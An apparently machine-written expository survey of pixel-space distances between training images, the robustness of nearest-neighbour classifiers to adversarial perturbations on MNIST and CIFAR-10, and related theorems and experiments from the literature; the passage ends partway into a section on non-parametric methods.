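# Pixel-space distance to training images as a measure of adversarial robustness, and the robustness of nearest-neighbour classifiers

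## Pixel distances, nearest-neighbour classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Its adversarial robustness is the degree to which its labels stay correct when someone makes small changes to images to cause mistakes. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way have very little robustness, and a change too faint for a person to notice is often enough to turn a right label into a wrong one. However, when images are compared as lists of numbers, the distance between a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck is much larger than the changes that fool the networks. Some researchers infer from this that robust classifiers must exist. Some also infer that the nearest-neighbour classifier, a very simple method that copies the label of the closest stored image, is already robust. Others reject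 one or both inferences.

### Images as points in pixel space

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of small images. MNIST consists of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. US Census Bureau employees and high-school students wrote the digits, and the makers of the dataset shifted each one so that its centre of mass is in the middle of the frame. According to their web page, *THE MNIST DATABASE*, nearest-neighbour methods make fewer errors when the digits are centred by their bounding box instead, an early indication that pixel distances depend on how the images are aligned.

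CIFAR-10 is a harder collection, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. It has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes of equal size that include birds, frogs, ships and trucks. In the binary version, each file holds 10,000 images, and each image is a label followed by 3,072 numbers: 1,024 red values, row by row, then 1,024 green and 1,024 blue.

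A point in pixel space is a list of pixel values, each of which is a coordinate. An MNIST digit is therefore a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072. The stored values run from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts every coordinate between 0 and 1. Each space contains every possible image of its size, nearly all of which look like static.

Two ways of measuring distance recur throughout the literature. For images x and z with coordinates xᵢ and zᵢ,

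ℓ∞ distance = the largest of the values |xᵢ − zᵢ|

ℓ2 distance = √( Σ (xᵢ − zᵢ)² )

The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any one coordinate, while the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance, which combines the changes in all coordinates. They can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 in both norms, while shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 but an ℓ2 distance of 2.8.

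The second figure follows from a general rule. Changing each of d coordinates by ε gives an ℓ2 length of √(dε²) = ε√d, which is the maximum within an ℓ∞ budget of ε. The usual budgets convert as follows.

| Data | Coordinates | Change in every coordinate (ℓ∞) | Resulting ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2/255 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |

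Any change within an ℓ∞ limit of ε is also within an ℓ2 limit of √d · ε, but the reverse is not true. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 1.74 can spread a small change over the whole image or turn a single pixel from black to white, since a full change in three colour values has length √3, or about 1.73. On MNIST, an ℓ2 limit of 8.4 is enough to reverse 70 pixels completely, which can add a stroke to a digit or erase one. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) describes ℓ2 changes of length √d · 8/255 as only slightly different from ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, but the ℓ2 limit also allows many changes that the ℓ∞ limit does not.

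Whether a budget looks small beside the gaps between classes also depends on the norm. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found that the smallest distance between digits of different classes, in a sample of 10,000 MNIST images, was 0.88 in ℓ∞ and 3.03 in ℓ2. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is about a third of that ℓ∞ distance, but converted to ℓ2 it becomes 8.4, nearly three times the ℓ2 distance. The mismatch is milder on CIFAR-10, where the smallest ℓ2 distance was 3.61, about twice the converted budget of 1.74.

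### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Suppose a classifier f gives an image x its correct label y. An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ, with δ inside the perturbation budget, for which f(x + δ) ≠ y. This definition assumes that y is still the correct label for x + δ, which holds only if the budget is small enough. Researchers usually set the ℓ∞ budget at 0.1 or 0.3 for MNIST and between 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Risse and colleagues knew of no stated reason for these choices other than custom.

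*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) supplies the definitions that later work builds on. The robustness radius of a classifier at an input is the distance from that input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. No attack that stays within that radius can succeed. A large radius is not enough, because a classifier that gives every input the same label has an infinite one. The measure that matters is robust accuracy, which the paper calls astuteness. It is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and keeps labelling correctly under every change up to a given size.

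Robust accuracy is hard to measure because it requires a classifier to be correct under every change within the budget. A successful attack proves that the robustness radius is no larger than the change it used, but after a failed attack, a better search might still find a change that works. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound. Even these upper bounds are very low for ordinary networks. Risse and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network with standard training on CIFAR-10, and its robust accuracy was 40% at a budget of 1/255 and 1% at 4/255.

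A theorem in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) shows clearly why the position of the decision boundary matters so much. It considers two classes and an ℓ2 budget, and defines a classifier's excess error under attack as its error rate under attack minus the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach without an attack. This excess is at least half of, and at most equal to, the sum of the classifier's excess error on unaltered inputs and the probability that an input lies within the budget of a point with the other label. Apart from ordinary mistakes, then, the damage an attacker can do depends on how many inputs are close to the boundary.

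Adversarial training aims to move the decision boundary away from the data. At each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of images and repeatedly moves each one a little in a direction that increases the network's error, pulling it back if it leaves the budget. It then adjusts the network's weights so that the altered images also receive the right labels. TRADES, a widely used variant, minimises the ordinary error on the original image together with any difference between the network's outputs on the original and altered images. The person running the training has to choose the norm and the budget beforehand. The resulting networks are only partly robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% for 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The best model reached 75.28%. Its accuracy on unaltered images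 was 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best network without adversarial training.

### The nearest-neighbour rule and its boundary

The 1-nearest-neighbour rule, or 1-NN, involves no training in this sense. It stores the training images, computes the distance from a new image to each of them, and copies the label of the closest. The k-NN rule finds the k closest training images and takes a majority vote among their labels. Both normally use ℓ2 distance, whereas most robustness work sets budgets in ℓ∞, so the conversion above is often needed. k-NN is reasonably accurate on clean digits. LeCun's *MNIST handwritten digit database* lists a test error of 5.0% for k-NN on raw pixels, compared with 12.0% for a linear classifier.

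Each training image has a Voronoi cell, the region of pixel space closer to that image than to any other training image. Two neighbouring cells meet in a flat face, which is part of the plane (in 784 dimensions, a hyperplane) that bisects the line between their training images at right angles. The decision boundary of 1-NN consists of the faces between cells with different labels, since crossing a face between cells with the same label doesn't change the predicted label.

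The robustness radius of 1-NN at an image is therefore the distance to the nearest cell with another label. One earlier attack searched for that cell along straight lines towards training images of other classes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, show that this method can overestimate the radius by any factor, because the line may meet the boundary at a shallow angle when a much shorter path leads directly to it. Computing all the cells is also impractical, because with MNIST's 784 coordinates the standard bound on the work grows with the 392nd power of the number of training images.

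Their own method does not need the full diagram. For each training image of another class, it finds the shortest change that brings the input at least as close to that image as to every training image of the true class. Each search is a convex quadratic program, which computers can solve efficiently, and the length of the shortest change found is the exact ℓ2 robustness radius. The corresponding problem is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind, so published radii for large networks are usually bounds rather than exact values.

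Three distances summarise where an image stands. Its own-class distance runs to the nearest training image of its true class, and its other-class distance to the nearest training image of any other class. The margin is the other-class distance minus the own-class distance, and 1-NN labels the image correctly when the margin is positive. (*Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026), a paper on learned distance functions, uses the names "hit" and "miss" for similar distances, but counts from the predicted class instead of the true one.)

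The robustness radius is smaller than the other-class distance, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a training image of a cat is at 0 on a line, a training image of a truck is at 10, and a new picture of a cat is at 4. The truck is 6 away, but the boundary is at the midpoint, 5, so a change of just over 1 is enough to fool the classifier. The margin here is 6 − 4 = 2, and the robustness radius is half of that. In more dimensions the radius can be larger than half the margin but never smaller, as Hagai and Weiss prove.

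### Three questions

Arguments from pixel distance often slide between three claims that need separate evidence.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the distances between classes show that a robust classifier exists. They find that standard image collections are r-separated, meaning that images of different classes are at least 2r apart, for values of r above the usual perturbation budgets. A decision boundary can therefore stay at least r away from every image in the collection. Opponents hold that robustness and accuracy are inherently in conflict. Their argument has force if classes touch or overlap in the full population of images, even if they are separated in a sample.

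The existence proof does not establish that 1-NN is the robust classifier. The classifier in the proof compares an image's distances to entire classes, including members nobody has photographed, and Yang and colleagues point out that it differs from 1-NN on any finite sample. In the example of the cat and the truck, the new cat is far from the truck, but 1-NN is still fragile because the nearest stored cat is far away. Like Hagai and Weiss, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, consider nearest-neighbour classifiers naturally robust, provided that the classes are separate and the training images dense enough. In contrast, Wang and colleagues (2018) conclude that k-NN with a fixed k is inherently fragile wherever the same image could carry either label, because its robustness radius there shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

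The last claim is that pixel distances in the data predict how robust a trained neural network will be. Risse and colleagues tend towards this view, and use the distances between classes to judge how much robustness is reasonable to expect on a given dataset. Sceptics reply that a network's decision boundary is a product of training and may run close to an image however far away the other classes are. The CIFAR-10 figures give the sceptics some support. In the sample that Risse and colleagues measured, no two images of different classes were closer than 0.27 in ℓ∞, more than eight times the budget of 8/255. Yet attacks within that budget defeat the most robust network in Bunzel's survey on about a quarter of the test images.

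## The view that distances between classes show how robust a classifier can be

When the best adversarially trained network fails on a quarter of CIFAR-10's test images, images of different classes might be too alike for any classifier to withstand the attack, or a better classifier might exist that current training methods do not find. Yang and colleagues use measured distances and a theorem to argue for the second explanation.

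### Measuring the gap

For each test image and each training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label and recorded the ℓ∞ distance. The smallest distance in each dataset is the critical one, because r-separation must hold for every pair of images with different labels. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used SVHN, which contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class selection from the large ImageNet photograph collection.

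The distance between classes should be compared with twice the perturbation budget ε. If two images of different classes are no more than 2ε apart, some point lies within ε of both, and a classifier can give that point only one label.

| Data | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Budget ε | 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
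| MNIST, larger budget | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

Every distance is larger than 2ε, but by widely varying margins. On Restricted ImageNet the test distance is 22 times 2ε, mostly because ε is tiny, while on SVHN it is less than twice 2ε. For MNIST, Yang and colleagues used only ε = 0.1, which makes the gap look large, at four times 2ε. At ε = 0.3, the gap is only about a third larger than 2ε.

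Yang and colleagues left a few images out of their training figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. One SVHN picture occurs twice in the training set, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, and they dropped both copies and one very noisy image, out of 73,257. In Restricted ImageNet, they dropped three photographs that each occur twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy images. These exclusions are reasonable, since a handful of bad labels can hardly affect robust accuracy. However, with the duplicates left in, the smallest distance between classes is exactly zero in both training sets, so a single labelling error can reduce the measured separation of an entire dataset to zero.

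The smallest distance is therefore a fragile measure of how far apart classes are. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness. They conclude that a large distance between classes is desirable, because an attacker then has to change an input more, but that the field has no standard way to measure this distance on real datasets.

Risse and colleagues also rely on smallest distances, and argue that nobody can call a perturbation small or large without reference to the data. Half the smallest distance between classes is a ceiling on the budget at which any classifier can be perfectly robust on a given set of images. Their measurements imply these ceilings:

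| Data | Norm | Smallest distance between classes | Ceiling on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 3.03 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.27 | 0.135 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 3.61 | 1.8 |

In ℓ∞, the usual budgets are all below the ceiling.

### From separation to a robust classifier

The existence theorem of Yang and colleagues needs no facts about images beyond the gap. Suppose there are C classes, and let class i stand for the set of all images that belong to it, collected or not. Suppose that any two classes are at least 2r apart. For an image x, define one score per class:

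fᵢ(x) = dist(x, class i) / r

Here dist(x, class i) is the distance from x to the closest member of class i. The classifier picks the class with the lowest score.

The proof first shows that each score is Lipschitz with constant 1/r, meaning that moving x to x′ changes the score by at most dist(x, x′)/r. This holds because, by the triangle inequality, the move changes the distance from x to any class by at most dist(x, x′). An attacker who can move x by at most r can therefore change each score by at most 1.

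For an unaltered image x of class y, the score for y is at least 2 lower than every other score. Since x belongs to class y, its distance to that class is 0, so f_y(x) = 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so every other score is at least 2r/r = 2.

Together, these two facts imply that after any change of size r or less, the score of the true class is at most 1 and every other score is at least 1. The true class still has the lowest score, with a tie possible only if the change has size exactly r. The classifier therefore labels every image correctly under any change smaller than r, so its robust accuracy is 100%. The triangle inequality holds in every norm, so the argument works for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

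The zero in the second step depends on measuring distance to the whole class, which no finite training set contains. With only stored images to compare against, the gap between the scores shrinks from 2 to the margin divided by r. The classifier is the same as 1-NN only with infinitely many examples or full knowledge of the classes. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for 1-NN in practice, where 1-NN does much worse.

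It also doesn't show whether a neural network could represent such a classifier. To find out, Yang and colleagues trained standard networks with the test images included in the training data. Robust accuracy was 99.99% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, 99.98% on MNIST at 0.1, and 99.90% on SVHN at 0.031. Without access to the test images, their best CIFAR-10 network reached 52%. Standard networks are evidently flexible enough to be robust on images they were trained on, but a network can achieve this by memorising those images.

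Yang and colleagues blame the shortfall largely on poor generalisation. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on the training images and 44% on the test images. For TRADES, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced this gap from 43 percentage points to 26 but raised robust accuracy on the test images only from 49% to 52%.

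### Counting the errors that close pairs force

The smallest distance between images from different classes doesn't show whether one such pair is close together or thousands are. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, solve this problem by calculating the lowest robust error that any classifier could have on a given set of images from two classes.

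They start from the conflict described above. If a cat and a truck are no more than 2ε apart, every classifier must fail on at least one of them. The minimum number of errors is therefore at least the largest number of conflicting cat–truck pairs that can be matched using each image only once. The König–Egerváry theorem, a classical result about such matchings, guarantees that some classifier makes exactly that many errors.

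Suppose that images are points on a line and the budget is 1, so that a cat and a truck conflict if they are at most 2 apart. There are cats at 0, 3 and 10, and trucks at 1.5, 4 and 20. Three pairs conflict: the cat at 0 with the truck at 1.5, the cat at 3 with the truck at 1.5, and the cat at 3 with the truck at 4. Every classifier fails on at least one image in each conflicting pair. The first and third pairs have no image in common, so every classifier fails on at least two of the six images. Two is the exact minimum, because a classifier that fails on the cat at 3 and the truck at 1.5 can be robust on the other four. With a budget of 0.4 there are no conflicts, and a perfectly robust classifier exists.

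For two equally common classes, the general formula is

lowest possible robust error = ½ (1 − D_ε)

where D_ε is the share of each class left without a partner in the best matching. In the example D_ε is 1/3, which gives an error of 1/3, or two images in six. D_ε is an optimal transport cost, meaning the lowest total cost of moving one distribution onto another, when a move of up to 2ε is free and any longer move costs 1. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a simpler proof of the formula.

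In ℓ∞, the bounds for real images are almost always zero. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7. On MNIST the bound stayed at zero until the budget reached 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey and no classifier can do better than guess. On CIFAR-10 it stayed at zero until about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. Pydi and Jog compared classes 3 and 5 (cats and dogs in CIFAR-10) and also found a bound of zero for budgets as high as 40/255.

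Trained networks fall well short of these limits. Bhagoji and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 stopped converging at ℓ2 budgets above 1.5, although Pydi and Jog's bound for cats and dogs is still zero at a budget of 3. The gap between the bound and the best network grows with the budget and is largest on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues cite both papers as further evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on the standard datasets.

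With more than two classes, counting pairs is no longer enough. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) uses a conflict hypergraph, which records the groups of images that an attacker could make identical. Suppose an attacker can make any two of three images from different classes identical, and the classifier may choose its labels at random. If the attacker cannot make all three identical, the classifier can give each of the two competing labels a probability of one half wherever two images can be made identical, and so be right half the time on each image. If the attacker can make all three identical, the probabilities of the three labels for the resulting image must add up to 1, and the average success rate drops to a third. The lowest possible error can then be found by solving a linear program with one constraint for each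 group of images that can be made identical.

### Separated samples and overlapping classes

These calculations all use a finite set of images. Any finite set of distinct images has some gap between its classes, even if the classes overlap completely in the wider population. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 50,000 images are so sparse that the gap can be large.

Yang and colleagues repeated their measurements after giving every image a random label. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label fell from 0.220 to 0.098, and they conclude that real classes are better separated than arbitrary groups. But 0.098 is still well above the required 2ε, which is 0.062. CIFAR-10 with random labels therefore passes the separation test too, and the theorem gives a perfectly robust classifier for those images, although no classifier could predict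 the random label of a new image. The average distances are almost the same, 0.479 with the real labels and 0.475 with random ones. So at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the test mostly shows that the images are far from one another, whatever their class. It is more informative on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, where the real labels pass and the random labels fail, with a smallest distance of 0.290 against a required 0.6.

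The smallest distance between classes also falls as the number of comparisons rises. In Risse and colleagues' sample of 10,000 MNIST images, which contains about 50 million pairs, it was 0.88. Comparing all test images with all training images involves 600 million pairs and gives 0.812, and comparing the training images with one another involves 1.8 billion and gives 0.737. For CIFAR-10, the same three comparisons give 0.27, 0.220 and 0.212. Three measurements are too few to show where the decline ends, but the smallest distance in the whole population must be lower than any of them.

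Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not establish perfect robustness on the full population. They argue that any close pairs of images from different classes are too rare to have appeared in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness on those test sets should still be possible. If one assumes that the collected images are representative of everything in each class, the theorem also applies to the population.

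The first half of the reply has some statistical support, since none of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images lies within 2ε of a training image of another class. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new images would. But this bound covers only closeness to the 50,000 training images, while the theorem requires new images to be far from every possible image of another class.

Pydi and Jog also warn that the bound may not be zero for the true distributions. To see how much the bound could change, they replaced each image with a cloud of randomly perturbed copies, following a normal distribution. With wide clouds, the lowest possible error on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3 rose from 0 to 25%. These clouds are far too wide to be realistic. Their standard deviation is half the average distance between images of the two classes, so the noise on each pixel value is larger than the entire range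 from black to white. The 25% is therefore a poor estimate of the limit for natural photographs, but it shows that the bound depends heavily on assumptions about images outside the sample.

### The cost of robustness when classes overlap

If the classes overlap, even the best possible classifier may have to sacrifice accuracy for robustness. Bhagoji and colleagues work this out exactly for two classes that follow normal distributions with the same spread and opposite means. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can shift every feature by ε towards the other class, so a feature whose mean is smaller than ε in magnitude becomes useless.

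Suppose that one strong feature has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, that 400 weak features have means of +0.1 and −0.1, and that all of them have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their formulas give these error rates for a budget of 0.1:

| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack (uses all features) | 1.3% | 34% |
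| Best under attack (uses only the strong feature) | 16% | 18% |

No classifier has a low error in both columns. The averages of the two classes are 2 apart in ℓ∞, which is ten times 2ε. But individual examples from the two classes overlap, so the lowest possible error under attack is 18%.

Tsipras and colleagues used a similar construction to argue that accuracy and robustness are inherently in conflict. Yang and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that normal distributions extend without limit, so the classes in that construction are not r-separated. The second is that the theorem requires a perturbation budget at least as large as the full distance between the two classes' means on each weak feature. Only the first objection applies to the example above, where the budget is half that distance. The dispute therefore still depends on whether real classes overlap, which we cannot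 determine from the samples.

When the classes overlap, a theorem from October 2026 limits how far optimising for robustness can move the decision boundary. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare two classifiers for a two-class problem: the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest error without an attack, and the classifier with the lowest error under an attack of size ε. In any bounded part of the space, the distance between their decision boundaries is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. For small ε, these rates are the best possible in general.

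The result assumes that both classes have continuous densities and that, near the Bayes boundary, the difference between the densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. It doesn't require a gap between the classes. Under these assumptions, the two classifiers disagree only in a thin strip where both labels are almost equally likely, so choosing the robust one reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly when ε is small. This upper limit on the loss of accuracy is stated in terms of the boundary's position and gives no direct figure for the error rate. The robust classifier may still resist attacks poorly, because if many images lie close to the boundary, even the best classifier under attack will fail on many of them.

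In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so a "small" budget may have to be much smaller than those in use. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for classifiers learned from finite data, but it requires enough examples to cover the space densely. They roughly estimate that this would take at least on the order of 1/ε^d examples in d dimensions, and their proof requires more. For MNIST at a budget of 0.1, that is 10^784 images, compared with the 60,000 in its training set.

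## The view that nearest-neighbour classification is naturally robust

The classifier in the existence theorem uses distances to whole classes, while 1-NN uses only distances to stored images. Hagai and Weiss, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, argue that this difference shrinks as training images fill in each class, and that 1-NN then becomes robust without adversarial training. Both papers support the theory with experiments on real images. The theory starts from a short calculation about a single image.

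### The margin guarantee

Suppose an image has an own-class distance of a and a larger other-class distance of b, and an attacker moves it by a length t. By the triangle inequality, the altered image is at most a + t from its old own-class neighbour and at least b − t from every training image of another class. 1-NN therefore still gives the right label if

a + t < b − t, which means t < (b − a)/2

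The 1-NN prediction for an image stays the same under any change shorter than half the image's margin. This holds for any image with a positive margin, regardless of the number or source of the training images.

In the worst case, the image lies on the line between its two neighbours, and the plane midway between them is half the margin away. If the neighbours are instead in perpendicular directions from the image, at distances of 3 and 4, they are 5 apart. The plane is then (4² − 3²)/(2 × 5) = 0.7 from the image, compared with 0.5 for half the margin.

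A training image's own-class distance is zero because the image itself is stored, so its margin equals its other-class distance. If the closest two training images of different classes are d₀ apart, 1-NN is therefore correct on every training image under any change shorter than d₀/2. Adversarial training gives no such guarantee, even for the images it trains on. But the 1-NN guarantee is easy to obtain, since it holds just as well for CIFAR-10 with random labels.

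A new image has an own-class distance a greater than zero, which reduces the margin. If the classes are at least d₀ apart, the guaranteed radius is (d₀ − a)/2, which reaches zero when a equals d₀. Hagai and Weiss prove that robust accuracy on test images at a budget of d₀/2 approaches 100% as the training set grows without limit, because a falls to zero while the other-class distance stays at least d₀. However, a can fall extremely slowly. If the images of a class vary in k independent ways, halving a takes about 2^k times as many images, or about a thousand times as many when k is 10.

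The classes must be further apart to withstand an ℓ∞ attacker, because 1-NN normally uses ℓ2 distance. An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows an ℓ2 perturbation of up to ε√d, where d is the input dimension, so the classes must be 2ε√d apart in ℓ2. In the samples that Risse and colleagues measured, CIFAR-10 only just meets this requirement at ε = 8/255, while MNIST falls far short at ε = 0.3.

Hagai and Weiss defend the assumption of separate classes by pointing out that researchers choose budgets too small to change an image's true label. If so, the classes must be more than 2ε apart in the attacker's norm. This is a much weaker condition than being more than 2ε√d apart in ℓ2, by a factor of 28 on MNIST. 1-NN with ℓ∞ distance would avoid the extra factor, since the triangle inequality holds in every norm.

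### Classes as thin surfaces

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume a specific density of training data instead of an unlimited amount. They also assume that each class is a surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. For instance, rotating and thickening one handwritten 7 would produce a two-dimensional surface of images in MNIST's 784-dimensional pixel space. The other 782 directions lead off the surface, and the number of these directions is called the codimension. An attacker may start anywhere on the surface and move by up to ε, so a robust classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the surface. Ordinary training data lie on the surface and give a network little information about the rest of the tube.

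The argument that 1-NN is robust rests on the shape of its Voronoi cells. Suppose training points of one class are closely spaced along a horizontal line, and points of another class lie along a parallel line above. Each cell in the lower line is narrow from side to side because its neighbours are close, but it extends about halfway to the other line. Similarly, when points are densely sampled from a surface, their cells are thin along the surface and long perpendicular to it. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), which summarises the argument, says that adversarial examples are believed to exploit these perpendicular directions.

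To check this belief, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked networks trained to tell two concentric circles apart, and measured the angle between each adversarial change and the circle. In codimension 1, 88% of the changes were within 10° of perpendicular, compared with 11% of random directions. In codimension 100, the figure was 96%, but this is weak evidence because about 92% of random directions are also that close to perpendicular.

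Their sampling theorem uses two quantities. The reach is half the distance between the two closest classes, and therefore the furthest that any decision boundary can stay from all of them. The sampling distance δ is the largest distance from any point of a class to its nearest training image of that class. Consider a point in the tube around one class:

- Its nearest training image of the right class is at most ε + δ away.
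- Every image of another class is at least 2 × reach − ε away.

1-NN is right throughout the tube if the first distance is no larger than the second, which gives

δ ≤ 2(reach − ε)

This is the margin guarantee applied to every point of a class at once. If every point is within δ of a training image of its own class and at least 2 × reach from every training image of another class, the robustness radius is at least reach − δ/2. The training images can lie up to τ off the surfaces, but the bound on δ then shrinks by τ.

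For comparison, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model adversarial training as a method that gets every point right within a ball around each training image, with a radius equal to the reach, and may do anything elsewhere. The balls cover the tube only if ε + δ is no larger than the reach, so the condition becomes

δ ≤ reach − ε

Ball training therefore needs training images twice as close together.

Even the easier condition is hard to meet in pixel space. The smallest ℓ2 distance measured between CIFAR-10 images of different classes is 3.61. If that were the true distance between classes, the reach would be about 1.8. To meet the condition at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which one of the RobustBench leaderboards uses, every possible image would need a training image of its own class within 2.6, which is less than the distance between the closest images of different classes in the sample.

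### Two parallel planes

The difference between the two conditions is easiest to see on flat surfaces. Suppose each class is a k-dimensional plane, the planes are 2 apart, and ε = 0.5. The reach is then 1, so the general conditions require δ ≤ 1 for 1-NN and δ ≤ 0.5 for ball training.

Because the planes are flat, Pythagoras' theorem gives exact limits. A point 0.5 above one plane is at most √(0.5² + δ²) from a training point on it. For 1-NN, this distance must not exceed the distance to the other plane, 1.5, so δ can be at most √2, or about 1.41. For ball training, the distance must not exceed the ball's radius of 1, so δ can be at most √0.75, or about 0.87.

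The number of points needed to cover a k-dimensional plane grows as 1/δ^k. Ball training thus needs about (1.41/0.87)^k = 1.63^k times as many points as 1-NN:

| Dimensions of each plane (k) | Training points for ball training, relative to 1-NN |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 times |
| 10 | 135 times |
| 20 | 18,000 times |

For any budget below the reach, the ratio is at least 2^(k/2), which is why Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call the saving exponential. But the saving is only relative, and if the planes had ten dimensions and a width of 20, a regular grid fine enough for 1-NN would still need more than 30 trillion points on each.

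The model of adversarial training is also pessimistic. A real network doesn't behave arbitrarily outside the balls, and a single flat boundary is enough to separate two parallel planes. The theorem compares only the two methods' guarantees, and their actual robustness may differ.

A related theorem shows that balls with the same radius as the tube fill almost none of it in high codimension. This is because most of the tube's volume is near its outer edge, where each ball has narrowed almost to a point. For 225 training points on a two-dimensional plane of width 20, with balls and tube both of radius 1, the balls fill at most 29% of the tube in codimension 10 and at most 0.7% in codimension 500, according to the formula.

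### Experiments on circles and planes

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested these ideas on two artificial datasets in which they could raise the codimension while keeping the samples dense. CIRCLES has two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3, and 1,000 random training points on each. PLANES has two squares, 20 wide and 2 apart, with training points on a regular grid and test points at the centres of the grid cells. The reach is 1 in both. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 units, and the results are averages over 20 training runs.

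On CIRCLES, networks with ordinary training became steadily less robust as the codimension rose. The extra coordinates are zero in every training point, so training never adjusts their weights, and an attacker can exploit the weights' random initial values. 1-NN classified the same adversarial examples almost perfectly in every codimension.

On PLANES, a network adversarially trained with a budget of 1 still had adversarial examples at smaller budgets, and the change needed to fool it shrank as the codimension rose. Increasing the training set from 450 points to 1,682 and then 6,498 made the network more robust, mainly in low codimensions. Even with the largest set, the network was less robust than 1-NN with 450 points, which made no errors at any budget tested.

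These results are less impressive for 1-NN than they look. The attacks on CIRCLES were computed against the networks and then transferred to 1-NN, so they did not test 1-NN's own weak points. The sampling theorem does cover those, because 1,000 points leave such small gaps on each circle that the theorem guarantees that 1-NN classifies correctly under nearly every change shorter than 1. The flaw in PLANES is that both squares use the same grid, so each training point has another directly opposite. The 1-NN boundary therefore lies exactly halfway between the planes whatever the spacing, and a single pair of opposite points would produce the same boundary as 450.

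In a follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) used the cells to train networks. Their algorithm moves a training image in the direction that increases the network's error and stops before the image is closer to a training image of another class than to its original. To save time, it checks only the ten nearest images in each other class. Training this way doesn't require choosing a perturbation budget, because the cells are larger where classes are farther apart.

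On PLANES in codimension 500, training with cells instead of balls raised accuracy under attack, averaged over all budgets tested, from 0.87 to 0.92. On MNIST it raised accuracy from 0.67 to 0.81, with most of the gain at ℓ∞ budgets above 0.3, the budget used for training with balls. On CIFAR-10 both methods scored 0.29.

### Why some local methods become robust and others do not

1-NN belongs to a large family of methods that label an input by a weighted vote of the training examples. Statisticians have long known when such methods reach the best possible accuracy with unlimited data. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, study when these methods also reach the best possible robust accuracy. They find that reaching the best possible accuracy does not guarantee this, even if the classes are more than 2r apart.

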